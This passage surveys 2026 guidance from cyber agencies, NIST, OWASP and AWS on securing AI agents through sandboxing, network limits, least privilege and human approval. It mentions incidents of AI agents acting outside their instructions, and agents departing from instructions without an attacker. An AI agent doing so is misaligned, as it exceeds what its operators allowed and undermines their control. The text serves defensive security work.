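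Government agencies first consider whether the job needs an agent with broad powers. In joint guidance from 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, withholding broad access to sensitive data, and expanding in small steps. The airline agent could be set up to fit most of this advice, but an assistant with access to someone's whole mailbox could not.

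The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they accept, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC says that agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. It grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Where an agent needs the internet and a list of permitted destinations can't provide enough control, the NCSC suggests routing traffic through software that requires a person's approval for any communication outside agreed boundaries. The NCSC has yet to publish its formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's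 *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

American standards are also unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, but its project page lists this work as still to be developed. ExecutiveGov reports that the plan covers both single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices, including least privilege and strict lists of network destinations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though companies that deploy agents can use them too. They focus on agents that depart from their instructions without an attacker's involvement, so they are only a partial guide to prompt injection.

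OWASP, the software-security project, lists the ten main risks for agent applications in 2026. AWS matches three of them (tool misuse, compromised supplier components and unexpected code execution) with controls such as tool gateways, software scanning and sandboxes.

These bodies largely agree on least privilege, refusal by default and human review of serious actions. Their agreement is a reasonable basis for a design, but it reflects expert judgement more than measurements of how much useful work an agent loses under these controls. David C of the NCSC writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after its safeguards, it may not be a good use for a language model.
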